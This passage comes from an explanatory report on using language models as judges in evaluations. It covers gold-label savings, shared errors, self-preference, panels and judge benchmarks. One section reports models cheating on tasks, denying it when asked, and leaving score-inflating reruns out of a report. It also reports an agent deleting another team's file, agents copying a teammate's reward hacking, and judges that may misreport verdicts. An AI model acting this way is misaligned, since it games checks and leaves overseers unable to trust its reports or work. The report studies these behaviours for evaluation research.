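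All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiments don't show how much today's judges could save, though the theorem doesn't depend on the models tested. A more lasting weakness is that the judges on *MMLU* only answered the questions themselves and compared answers, without having to assess anyone's reasoning. Those results therefore measure how well the judges answer questions more than how well they judge. *MT-Bench* is closer to what judges usually do.

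The correction has had similar results in practice. In the earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues review, it rarely increased the effective number of gold labels by more than a factor of 1.5, and never doubled it. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that look up documents before answering, added verdicts from GPT-4o-mini to 200 human-labelled examples. The judge accepted so many wrong answers that even large numbers of its verdicts couldn't replace a modest amount of human labelling.

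### Tasks that are easier to judge than to do

The theorem compares the judge's agreement rate with the candidate's score. These are comparable measures of ability only if judging a task is about as hard as doing it. A judge with unit tests or an official solution could agree with the gold labels 99% of the time on a candidate that scores 90%, even if the judge could solve few of the problems itself. The judge would then make a tenth as many mistakes as the candidate, and the limit would rise from two to twenty. Dorner and colleagues name tasks that are easier to judge than to do as one way around their result. Another is to train a specialised judge where there is plenty of data, as Kong and colleagues did for mathematical proofs.

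The theorem also doesn't apply to very hard benchmarks. If a candidate solves only 40% of the problems, a judge's agreement rate can't be both at least 50% and no higher than the candidate's score. The judge might still be the weaker solver and reduce the number of gold labels needed by only a small amount. For example, a judge that accepts 80% of this candidate's right answers and rejects 70% of its wrong ones has an agreement rate of 74%. Its *r*² is 0.24, so an evaluation that needed 1,000 gold labels would still need 760. To cut the number of labels by more than half, a judge needs a correlation with the truth above about 0.71, whatever the candidate's score.

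### Choosing which answers to label

The theorem assumes that experts label a random sample of answers, a condition Dorner and colleagues stated more fully in their January 2026 revision of the paper. A developer might do better by choosing the answers more carefully, for example by dividing them into groups and sampling from each. A judge that is weaker than the candidate overall could still be stronger in some groups. Dorner and colleagues tried this with the 57 subjects in *MMLU*. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, its verdicts never made one gold label worth more than two labels without them in any subject. When those two models judged GPT-4, one model's verdicts did so in six subjects and the other's in one.

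Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, grouped answers by the judge's score and had people label answers from each group in proportion to its size. Without this grouping, the squared error of the estimate was 1.07 to 1.62 times as large on three collections of human preferences, with Mistral and Qwen models as judges. Correcting the estimate as well could reduce the remaining error by only a few percent, apparently because grouping and correction use the same information in the judge's scores.

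The gains were larger on *AttributedQA*, where people decide whether the evidence a system cites supports its answer. Grouping by the scores of an automatic checker cut the squared error by a factor of up to 2.96. This is consistent with the theorem, because checking a citation is often easier than finding a good one.

Liu and colleagues also took more labels from groups where the checker's scores implied that people's verdicts would vary. For one system, people gave every answer in the checker's lowest-scoring groups the same verdict, so labels there were wasted. Moving those labels to other groups halved the squared error again, to less than a fifth of what simple random sampling would give.

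For another system, the same rule raised the squared error by 72%. The checker was almost certain that the answers in its highest-scoring group were well supported, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5. But people found only 77% of those answers well supported, and five labels were too few to estimate that share accurately. A developer can't tell in advance whether the rule will raise the error without knowing how far to trust the checker's confidence. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling. They also found that more accurate scores for individual systems didn't always make it easier to identify the best one.

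Other attempts to choose which items to label have had mixed results. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a second model to pick informative questions and cut the squared error by up to 28%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. *Who Drifted* (2026) cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that, as the number of labels grows, choosing them by the judge's uncertainty does no better than a fixed labelling budget. Both findings can hold if careful selection helps mainly with small samples.

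A judge's stated confidence is a poor guide to which items people should label. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs. Its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100, but its predictions were about three times as far off as chance variation among the people would explain. Lail then tried to separate the uncertainty that more labels could reduce from the uncertainty that reflects disagreement among people, which more labels can't resolve. Sending people the items estimated to have the most reducible uncertainty removed 83% more error than sending those with the most total uncertainty. However, choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked about as well.

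### Evidence from older models

The largest consistent savings come from other models' past results. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, used the graded answers of about 2,200 older models to predict which questions would reveal most about a new one. Their method needed a quarter to a fifth as many questions as random sampling to reach the same precision. This doesn't break the factor-of-two limit, because the method doesn't rely on a judge's verdicts, but someone had to grade all those earlier answers. On a benchmark where the method had no past results to learn from, each question it chose was worth at most 1.32 randomly chosen ones.

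Predictions based on older models may fail for a much better new one. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 ways of predicting a model's full benchmark score from a few questions. They concluded that the methods depend on new models resembling old ones and fail at the frontier, where developers need them most. The method of Wu and colleagues is safer because it uses the new model's results to correct its predictions. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, and the method's margins of error were about as reliable for recent models as for older ones.

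### More judges and stronger assumptions

The theorem also applies to the combined verdict of several judges. If that verdict is right no more often than the candidate, the panel at best doubles the value of each gold label, however many judges it has. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the gold-label correction to several cheap raters, but judges often make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label sentence pairs and found that their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent votes.

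A developer can also save labels by assuming limits on the judge's error rates, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds into the estimate. For example, a developer who already knows that a judge accepts between 85% and 95% of right answers needs fewer gold labels to estimate the rest. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes no such knowledge. But if the limits come from tests on weaker candidates, the developer is again assuming that the judge will do as well on a stronger one.

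## Whether a judge shares the candidates' errors or favours them

A judge may pass a wrong answer because it made the same mistake as the candidate, because the answer resembled its own writing, or despite having detected the error. Judging accuracy counts all three as false accepts, but the remedies differ. A judge that shares the candidate's mistakes needs to be replaced with one that can answer those questions correctly. If it favours related models, it only needs to be kept from grading them. More knowledge won't help a judge that detects an error and passes the answer anyway.

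An evaluator can often tell these failures apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Failure | What the evaluator does | What happens if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Asks the judge to answer the question before it sees the candidate's answer | The judge gives the same wrong answer |
| Self-preference | Replaces the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model | The judge is less likely to accept it |
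| Unfaithful reporting | Keeps the answer but changes what follows from the verdict | The verdict changes |

The last comparison needs care because a judge may check more thoroughly when there are signs that its verdict matters. A better test compares two set-ups with equal stakes, one in which the judge gains by passing the answer and one in which it gains by failing it. An honest judge should give the same verdicts in both.

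### When both models are wrong

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor guide to their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two models picked the same wrong option. The answers came from public leaderboards run by Stanford (Helm, 71 models) and the company Hugging Face (349 models).

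On Helm, when both models in a pair answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models could agree this often without having much in common, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Also, if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and appear to share an error. But these explanations don't account for the large differences between pairs. A Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

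More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. By the study's estimates for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If each is one standard deviation more accurate, this rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points. On the other leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared company about 7 and a shared base architecture about 8. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore a sensible precaution, but it may not help much if the judge and the candidate are both very accurate.

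To see how shared errors affect grading, Kim and colleagues used some models' own answers as the answer key for the others. Let *a* be how often judge and candidate agree when both are wrong. Then

reported score = share both get right + *a* × share both get wrong

For example, suppose a judge would get 80 of 100 questions right and marks two candidates in this way.

| | Weaker candidate | Stronger candidate |
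|---|---|---|
| True score | 70 | 90 |
| Both right | 65 | 78 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 8 |
| Reported score if *a* is 33% | 70 | 81 |
| Reported score if *a* is 60% | 74 | 83 |
| Reported score if *a* is 97% | 80 | 86 |

The last row uses the agreement rate that Kim and colleagues found between two closely related Llama models. If the weaker candidate agrees with the judge at that rate, and the stronger one at the average rate of 60%, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 3.

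On the real leaderboards, judges overstated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and understated the scores of more accurate ones. These judges only compared answers, so they couldn't have favoured any model's style, and the inflation must have come from shared errors. A judge that also reads the candidate's reasoning might notice some of those errors. Kim and colleagues advise measuring error rates against gold labels for each judge-candidate pair.

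### Measuring how alike two models are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA that allows for accuracy. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

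For questions with *m* options and models with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂,

expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*m* − 1)

The result is 0 for models that agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 for models that always agree. In the table above, the judge and the weaker candidate agree on 74% of the questions if *a* is 60%. With four options, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.58, so their similarity is 0.16 / 0.42, or about 0.38. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly favour different answers still count as similar.

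Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark, without an answer key, free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 *MMLU-Pro* questions. They measured each judge's similarity to the candidates separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. After they controlled for the candidates' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65, and it tended to be weaker for larger judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice questions, 51% to 41%.

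Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer applicants like themselves. But the correlation could reflect either shared mistakes or favouritism. Similar models make similar mistakes, and even an impartial judge would mark the mistakes it shares as correct. Similar models may also write alike, and a judge could favour writing like its own. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish that similarity caused the higher scores.

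They also compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, but Kim and colleagues found the same pattern using a different method.

If this trend continues, better judges will share a larger proportion of the candidates' mistakes, though not necessarily a larger number. Suppose two models each fail 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer to half of those, so they share mistakes on 15% of questions. If their successors each fail 10% but give the same wrong answer to three-quarters of those, they share mistakes on 7.5%. The better judge misses fewer wrong answers, but a second, similar model catches a smaller share of those it misses.

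Differences in knowledge also matter when one model's verdicts train another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones that had already learned the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. They gained most on tasks where the two models' errors overlapped least. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. A supervisor can therefore help a candidate by knowing different things, even if it doesn't know more overall.

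### Panels of judges

If judges made mistakes independently, a majority vote would correct many of them. When each of five judges is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For judges that are right 67.8% of the time, this is about 81%.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested panels made by asking one model for the same verdict several times, with some randomness in its replies. On *LLMBar*, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons between two responses, repeated verdicts from the Qwen3 models had error correlations between 0.944 and 0.972. At a correlation of 0.95, a judge with 67.8% accuracy that gets its first vote wrong also gets its second wrong about 97% of the time.

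With *n* votes and an error correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent votes that would give an equally precise average is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. Repeated verdicts from the MiniMax models had correlations of about 0.7, so five votes are equivalent to 1.3 independent votes, and an unlimited number to only 1.4. A judge that is always right would also repeat itself, so high correlation isn't a fault in itself. But repeating the question can only average out a judge's inconsistency, and these judges were already consistent.

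The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The total gain is about eight of the 419 comparisons, which is well within the range of chance. Because this judge did worse than a coin toss, five votes with independent errors would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. Qwen3-32B, which was right 67.8% of the time, better illustrates how correlation limits the benefit of voting. Five independent votes would have raised its accuracy to about 81%, but with a correlation of 0.95, the statistical model that Yang and colleagues use implies almost no gain.

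That model fits the evidence well. Predictions for panels made from a single judge on *LLMBar* were typically off by 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independence and by 0.8 when they allowed for the correlation.

Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their judges' errors were independent. Yang and colleagues conclude that mixing families does not by itself make errors independent when all the judges receive the same instructions. This is to be expected given the overlap that Kim and colleagues measured, and given the 32 judges whose combined verdicts were worth only about two independent votes. A mixed panel can still beat its individual members, however, so the result isn't a reason to avoid mixed panels.

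Replacing a weak judge can help much more than polling it repeatedly. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B raised accuracy on *LLMBar* from 46.3% to 61.7%. But upgrading didn't help on *PandaLM*, a broader set of comparisons, where Qwen3-32B scored 76.9% and the 1.7B model 77.9%. Successive MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 points on any dataset, and no judge was best on every dataset.

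Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts. Qwen3-4B and a stronger model, GLM-5.1, reached 89.7% accuracy together, 24 points above their accuracy in the first round but slightly below the 90.0% GLM-5.1 scored alone. The software counted any first-round verdict it couldn't read as a vote for the first response and didn't record how often this happened, so part of the apparent gain may come from that rule.

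Overlapping judgments can harm the people being judged. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of these applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so not every rejection was a mistake. But if one model wrongly rejected an applicant, the others would have been more likely to reject that applicant too.

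### When a judge prefers its own answers

A judge model may prefer its own answers because it is biased or because they are better. Gold labels can distinguish these explanations. The evaluator keeps only the comparisons in which exactly one answer is right, then looks separately at those where the judge's own answer was right and those where it was wrong.

| | Judge's own answer right | Judge's own answer wrong |
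|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 80 | 20 |
| Judge picks its own answer | 76 | 14 |

This hypothetical judge votes for itself 90 times out of 100. Of those votes, 76 are correct, and the 14 wrong ones may reflect bias.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 11 judges on mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, with each pair shown in both orders. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and were usually right to. When the two strongest judges chose their own answers to mathematics problems, the choice was correct more than 95% of the time.

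That figure could be high even if the judge always voted for itself without reading the other answer. If its own answer is correct in 95 of 100 comparisons, 95% of its votes will be correct. The same problem affects another of the study's main findings, that accuracy at solving tasks correlated with accuracy at judging them (correlations between 0.71 and 0.90). The judge's own answer was in every comparison, so a strong model could score well as a judge by always choosing itself.

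When its own answer was wrong, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, still chose that answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in factual knowledge. Stronger judges tended to do this more than weaker ones, although they were wrong less often. This makes such a judge poorly suited to correcting its own work.

Even these votes don't prove that a model favours itself. It may still have believed the reasoning behind its wrong answer, or it may have guessed because it couldn't tell which answer was right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. In the invented example, if the judge picks the replacement 11 times out of 20, only 3 of its 14 wrong votes for itself count as self-preference.

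Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. Judges were about as uncertain when the wrong answer was their own as when it was another model's, which supports the explanation that many of these votes were close to guesses.

The average hides a difference between models in how much they favour their own wrong answers. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave its own wrong answers an average 54% probability of being the better answer, 3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own 62%, which was 19 points more than it gave other models'. The small model was mostly guessing, while nearly a third of the large model's support for its own wrong answers depended on who wrote them. On news summaries, by contrast, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries less credit than other models' inferior ones.

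The correction may remove too much. A judge that favours familiar output in general will also favour wrong answers from models that write as it does, so subtracting those votes hides part of the preference. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, or only models of similar ability, but neither check excludes replacements with a familiar style.

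The two studies also disagree about whether a judge should reason before giving its verdict. Chen and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced votes for the judge's own wrong answers, and that models trained to reason at length reduced them further. Roytburg and colleagues found that, after their correction, reasoning had inconsistent effects and made some Qwen models favour themselves more. Reasoning could help a judge notice more mistakes without making it more impartial, which would explain both results.

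For someone who only needs correct verdicts, a wrong vote does the same harm whether the judge was guessing or favouring its own answer, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. Having a different model grade the answers removes the judge's preference for its own work, but if the judge was guessing, its replacement has to be better at the task. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current judges could be quite different.

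### Knowing the right verdict and not giving it

An evaluator needs evidence of what a judge had worked out to show that it misreported its verdict. Epoch AI had such evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, which noted in its transcript that reruns would inflate its scores but left the reruns out of its research report. A judge would do the equivalent if it identified a fatal error in an answer while reasoning and passed the answer anyway. Careless judges may also contradict themselves, so the evaluator would have to check whether the contradictions consistently favoured the same candidates.

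Asking a model what it did provides weaker evidence. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations of leading models. In July 2026, AISI published results for five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. It counted a model as cheating when the model broke the rules or went beyond the task to reach its goal. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

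*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when the researchers asked. A model might deny cheating because it didn't realise it had broken a rule. Researchers could check this by showing it the same actions as another model's work. If it recognised the violation there but denied its own, ignorance of the rule would be a poor explanation.

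The models were reporting on themselves, whereas a judge reports on another model and may have nothing to gain from a false verdict. The results are still relevant to judges that grade their own work, or whose verdicts affect their own training or replacement. They also make a judge's assurance that it graded honestly very weak evidence that it did.

### Whether better models behave better

A benchmark score measures ability, so it can justify trusting a judge's honesty only if more capable models also behave better. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, offers some evidence on whether they do. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Some of the rates below come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat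 Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

How often a model cheats seems to depend at least as much on its developer as on its capability. The two models that lead Epoch's general index, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both have low rates, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5. But OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, while Grok 4.7, a commercial model, cheated more than any of the open-weight ones. Rates can differ even between models from the same developer. Google released Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen within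 a week of each other, and one cheated more than twice as often as the other.

According to 茄子, AISI also thinks that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. With 475 runs per model, these differences are too small to show a trend across versions. The rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and definitions of cheating were different.

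Small differences in Gray Swan's table may also be due to chance, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a potential conflict of interest.

The rates include actions other than misreporting. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. A judge could be careful with other people's files and still grade dishonestly. Even so, records of past conduct helped to predict which doctors would face discipline, and a cheating rate may similarly reveal something that a test of ability misses. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training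 went on to misbehave more seriously. This makes it more plausible that models that cheat on their own tasks also tend to misgrade other models' work, but it doesn't test that directly.

A model's conduct can also depend on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated. Rejection deterred some agents, but 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

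The effect carried over to new tasks. Agents received a new problem and no record of teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These agents were doing tasks rather than grading work, so the experiments don't show that a judge becomes dishonest by reading dishonest work. But a judge has to read whatever the candidates submit, including their cheating. A model's low cheating rate when working alone is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave as a judge in a group of agents, particularly if it also does some of the group's work.

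## Testing judges on judging itself

A judge test is a benchmark that measures judging directly. It gives a judge outputs that already have gold labels and compares its verdicts with those labels, much as exam boards do when new markers grade a qualifying set. If a model does well, users don't have to infer its grading ability from its own exam scores, at least for outputs like those in the test.

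### Where the gold labels come from

Three widely used judge tests get their labels in different ways. In *MT-Bench*, experts compared two chat responses and voted for one or declared a tie. In *JudgeBench*, one of the two answers is objectively correct. *RewardBench* pairs a response its makers preferred with one they rejected. A developer can also create labels by planting a serious error in a sound answer, since the correct verdict on the edited answer is then known without another expert grading it.

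Labels can be partly predicted from features that have nothing to do with quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple programs to predict the labels from surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. These programs matched 67.4% of people's votes in *MT-Bench* and 62.4% of the labels in *RewardBench*; random guessing would match half. *RewardBench* limits the length of the chosen responses so that judges can't score higher by preferring long ones, but as a result, picking the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time.

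Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the *MT-Bench* figure reflects a flaw in the test or a real human preference for longer or tidier responses. Either way, a judge that matched 67% of those votes might not have understood either response. Good judges match around 80% to 85%, so they must be using more than surface features, but they beat a program that ignores the content by much less than they beat a coin toss.

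### Agreement, chance and ties

The simplest result of a judge test is the agreement rate, or judging accuracy. Cohen's kappa corrects it for matches that happen by chance. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

*p*<sub>e</sub> is the sum, over all possible verdicts, of the share of cases in which the judge gives that verdict times the share that have it as their gold label. When a judge and the labels both split evenly between two answers, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.5, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. A judge that accepts answers at random has a kappa of about zero, however high its agreement.

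*Reliability without Validity* is the largest comparison of judges on such tests. Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested their 21 judges in March and April 2026. On *MT-Bench*, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers conclude that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to tell good responses from bad by 34 to 41 percentage points.

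Much of that gap seems to come from how the researchers handled ties. When calculating agreement, they left out comparisons that people had called a tie, but they apparently kept them when calculating kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. If both figures described the same comparisons, *p*<sub>e</sub> would have to be 0.69, but the paper puts it at about one third because the labels divide roughly evenly among A, B and tie. With that value, a kappa of 0.511 means that Gemini matched only about 67% of all the labels.

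So the fall from 85% to 67% comes from including the ties, and only the further fall to 51% comes from correcting for chance. If both measures had left out the ties, Gemini's kappa would have been about 0.70. The low kappas do show that judges are poor at recognising when people consider two responses equally good, which matters for some uses but is a different fault from guessing.

Agreement and kappa also differ on *JudgeBench*, though by less, and its labels never include ties. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, agreed with 67% of the labels, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026, agreed with about 96%. If the labels are evenly split, 96% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.93, but Gemini's was 0.84, which corresponds to about 92% agreement. The agreement figure may leave out some verdicts here too, such as those where the judge declared a tie. Even 92% would be a large improvement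 on GPT-4o's 67%.

### Rankings that depend on the test

The same 21 judges ranked quite differently on the three tests. The table shows six of them, with each judge's rank in brackets.

| Judge | Kappa on *MT-Bench* | Kappa on *JudgeBench* | Kappa on *RewardBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1st) | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.90 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.88 (1st) | 0.88 (4th) |
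| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 (3rd) | 0.55 (13th) | 0.83 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) | 0.77 (17th) |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 (8th) | 0.31 (18th) | 0.75 (18th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) | 0.83 (10th) |

Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places in rank between their best and worst tests. Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, by 15 places according to the paper's table of ranks (14 in its summary).

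Part of this movement is noise. With 2,391 comparisons, each kappa on *MT-Bench* has a margin of error of about 0.03, and the judges in 5th and 17th place are only 0.035 apart, so Llama's high rank there means little. Its low rank on *JudgeBench* is much more informative, because the kappas on that test range from 0.27 to 0.88. A team that chose Llama for its *MT-Bench* rank and then used it to check whether answers were correct would have had one of the worst judges available.

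*MT-Bench* also does not show progress that is obvious on *JudgeBench*. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61 on *JudgeBench*, but only went from 0.45 to 0.45 to 0.46 on *MT-Bench*. *MT-Bench* measures how well a judge agrees with people's preferences, while *JudgeBench* measures whether it identifies correct answers. People also disagree with each other about what they prefer, which limits how closely any judge can match their votes.

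Norman and colleagues turned off or restricted the private reasoning of models that normally think before answering, so that all the judges worked under similar conditions. Some of these models would probably judge better, and perhaps rank differently, with full reasoning.

### Repeated verdicts and swapped answers

Evaluators measure repeat consistency by asking a judge the same question several times. They measure order effects by showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders. This gives the position bias, which is how far the share of wins for one position departs from half, and the flip rate, which is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order.

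A judge with high repeat consistency can still have a severe position bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge and had the worst position bias. Even a judge with a low position bias can change its verdict often when the responses swap places. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 2 percentage points, but it changed its verdict on 18% of *MT-Bench* pairs after the swap. These changes went about equally in both directions, so they cancelled out in the average.

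The flip rate limits accuracy. If one of two answers is correct and the judge changes its choice when the answers swap places, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 38% of *JudgeBench* pairs, so its accuracy over both orders can't exceed 81%, even if it judged every other pair correctly. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 8% of pairs on *MT-Bench* and 25% on *JudgeBench*. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on only about 2% of *JudgeBench* pairs, fewer than on *MT-Bench*, so order effects may now be a minor problem for the best judges.

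### Changes that should alter the verdict

All of these checks reward a judge for not changing its verdict. A judge that gave every answer the same mark would pass them all, so a judge test also has to include changes that should alter the verdict.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool from the research organisation RAND that does both. The tool uses a model to rewrite a sample of graded answers. Some rewrites change only the layout, wording or length, so the mark should stay the same. Others reverse the correct verdict, for instance by making a harmless answer break the rules. A person can accept, correct or discard each rewrite before the judge grades it.

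The researchers used the tool to test four judges on four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on all four. When a rewrite reversed the correct verdict, the judges gave the new correct verdict 63% of the time on *HarmBench*, a test about harmful content, and 50% of the time on *FORTRESS*, which covers threats to national security and public safety. These were mostly yes-or-no verdicts, so 50% is about as good as guessing.

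Dev and colleagues also conclude that changes in layout disturb judges more than changes in wording do. Their results are weak evidence for this because the tool counts how often a judge gives the expected mark, rather than how often it repeats the mark it gave the original. A judge that marked every essay one point too high would score zero for stability even though its marks never changed. On a set of school essays marked from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected mark to 35% to 53% of the essays with altered layouts, compared with 38% of exact copies. The low scores therefore reflect inaccurate marking at least as much as sensitivity to layout.

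Each of these figures is also based on very few cases, usually ten essays or answers per judge. A judge that gets seven out of ten right could have a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The trial is more useful as a demonstration of the tool than as a ranking of judges.

Its results on transcripts of AI agents at work show why a test needs some transcripts edited to break the rules and others edited to follow them. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both right 81% of the time, but they made different errors. Claude missed 5 of 16 planted violations and wrongly flagged one of 16 compliant transcripts, while Gemini missed two violations and wrongly flagged four compliant transcripts. Llama 4 Maverick, a much cheaper model, was right 91% of the time, and a panel of three judges did no better than Llama alone.

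Chen and colleagues tested sensitivity to changes in meaning more carefully, using scientific claims. Some of their edits, such as changing the format or the order of clauses, didn't change the meaning. Others made the claim stronger than the evidence allowed, by widening what it covered ("some patients" becoming "all patients") or by making it more certain ("may reduce" becoming "reduces"). Three people who didn't know which sentence was edited decided whether each edit had changed the claim. The study kept 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that didn't.

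The researchers asked seven judges for graded verdicts and set a cut-off for each judge so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after the harmless edits. On average, 94.5% did. But the judges changed their verdicts after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, at 56%, while Llama 4 Scout's was 9%.

Judges detected 38% of the claims that had been made wider but only 26% of those made more confident, and all seven judges did better on the wider claims. They detected a strengthened quantifier 45% of the time and a deleted hedge 21% of the time. If such a judge supplied the rewards in training, a candidate could learn to drop its hedges and would rarely lose marks for it.

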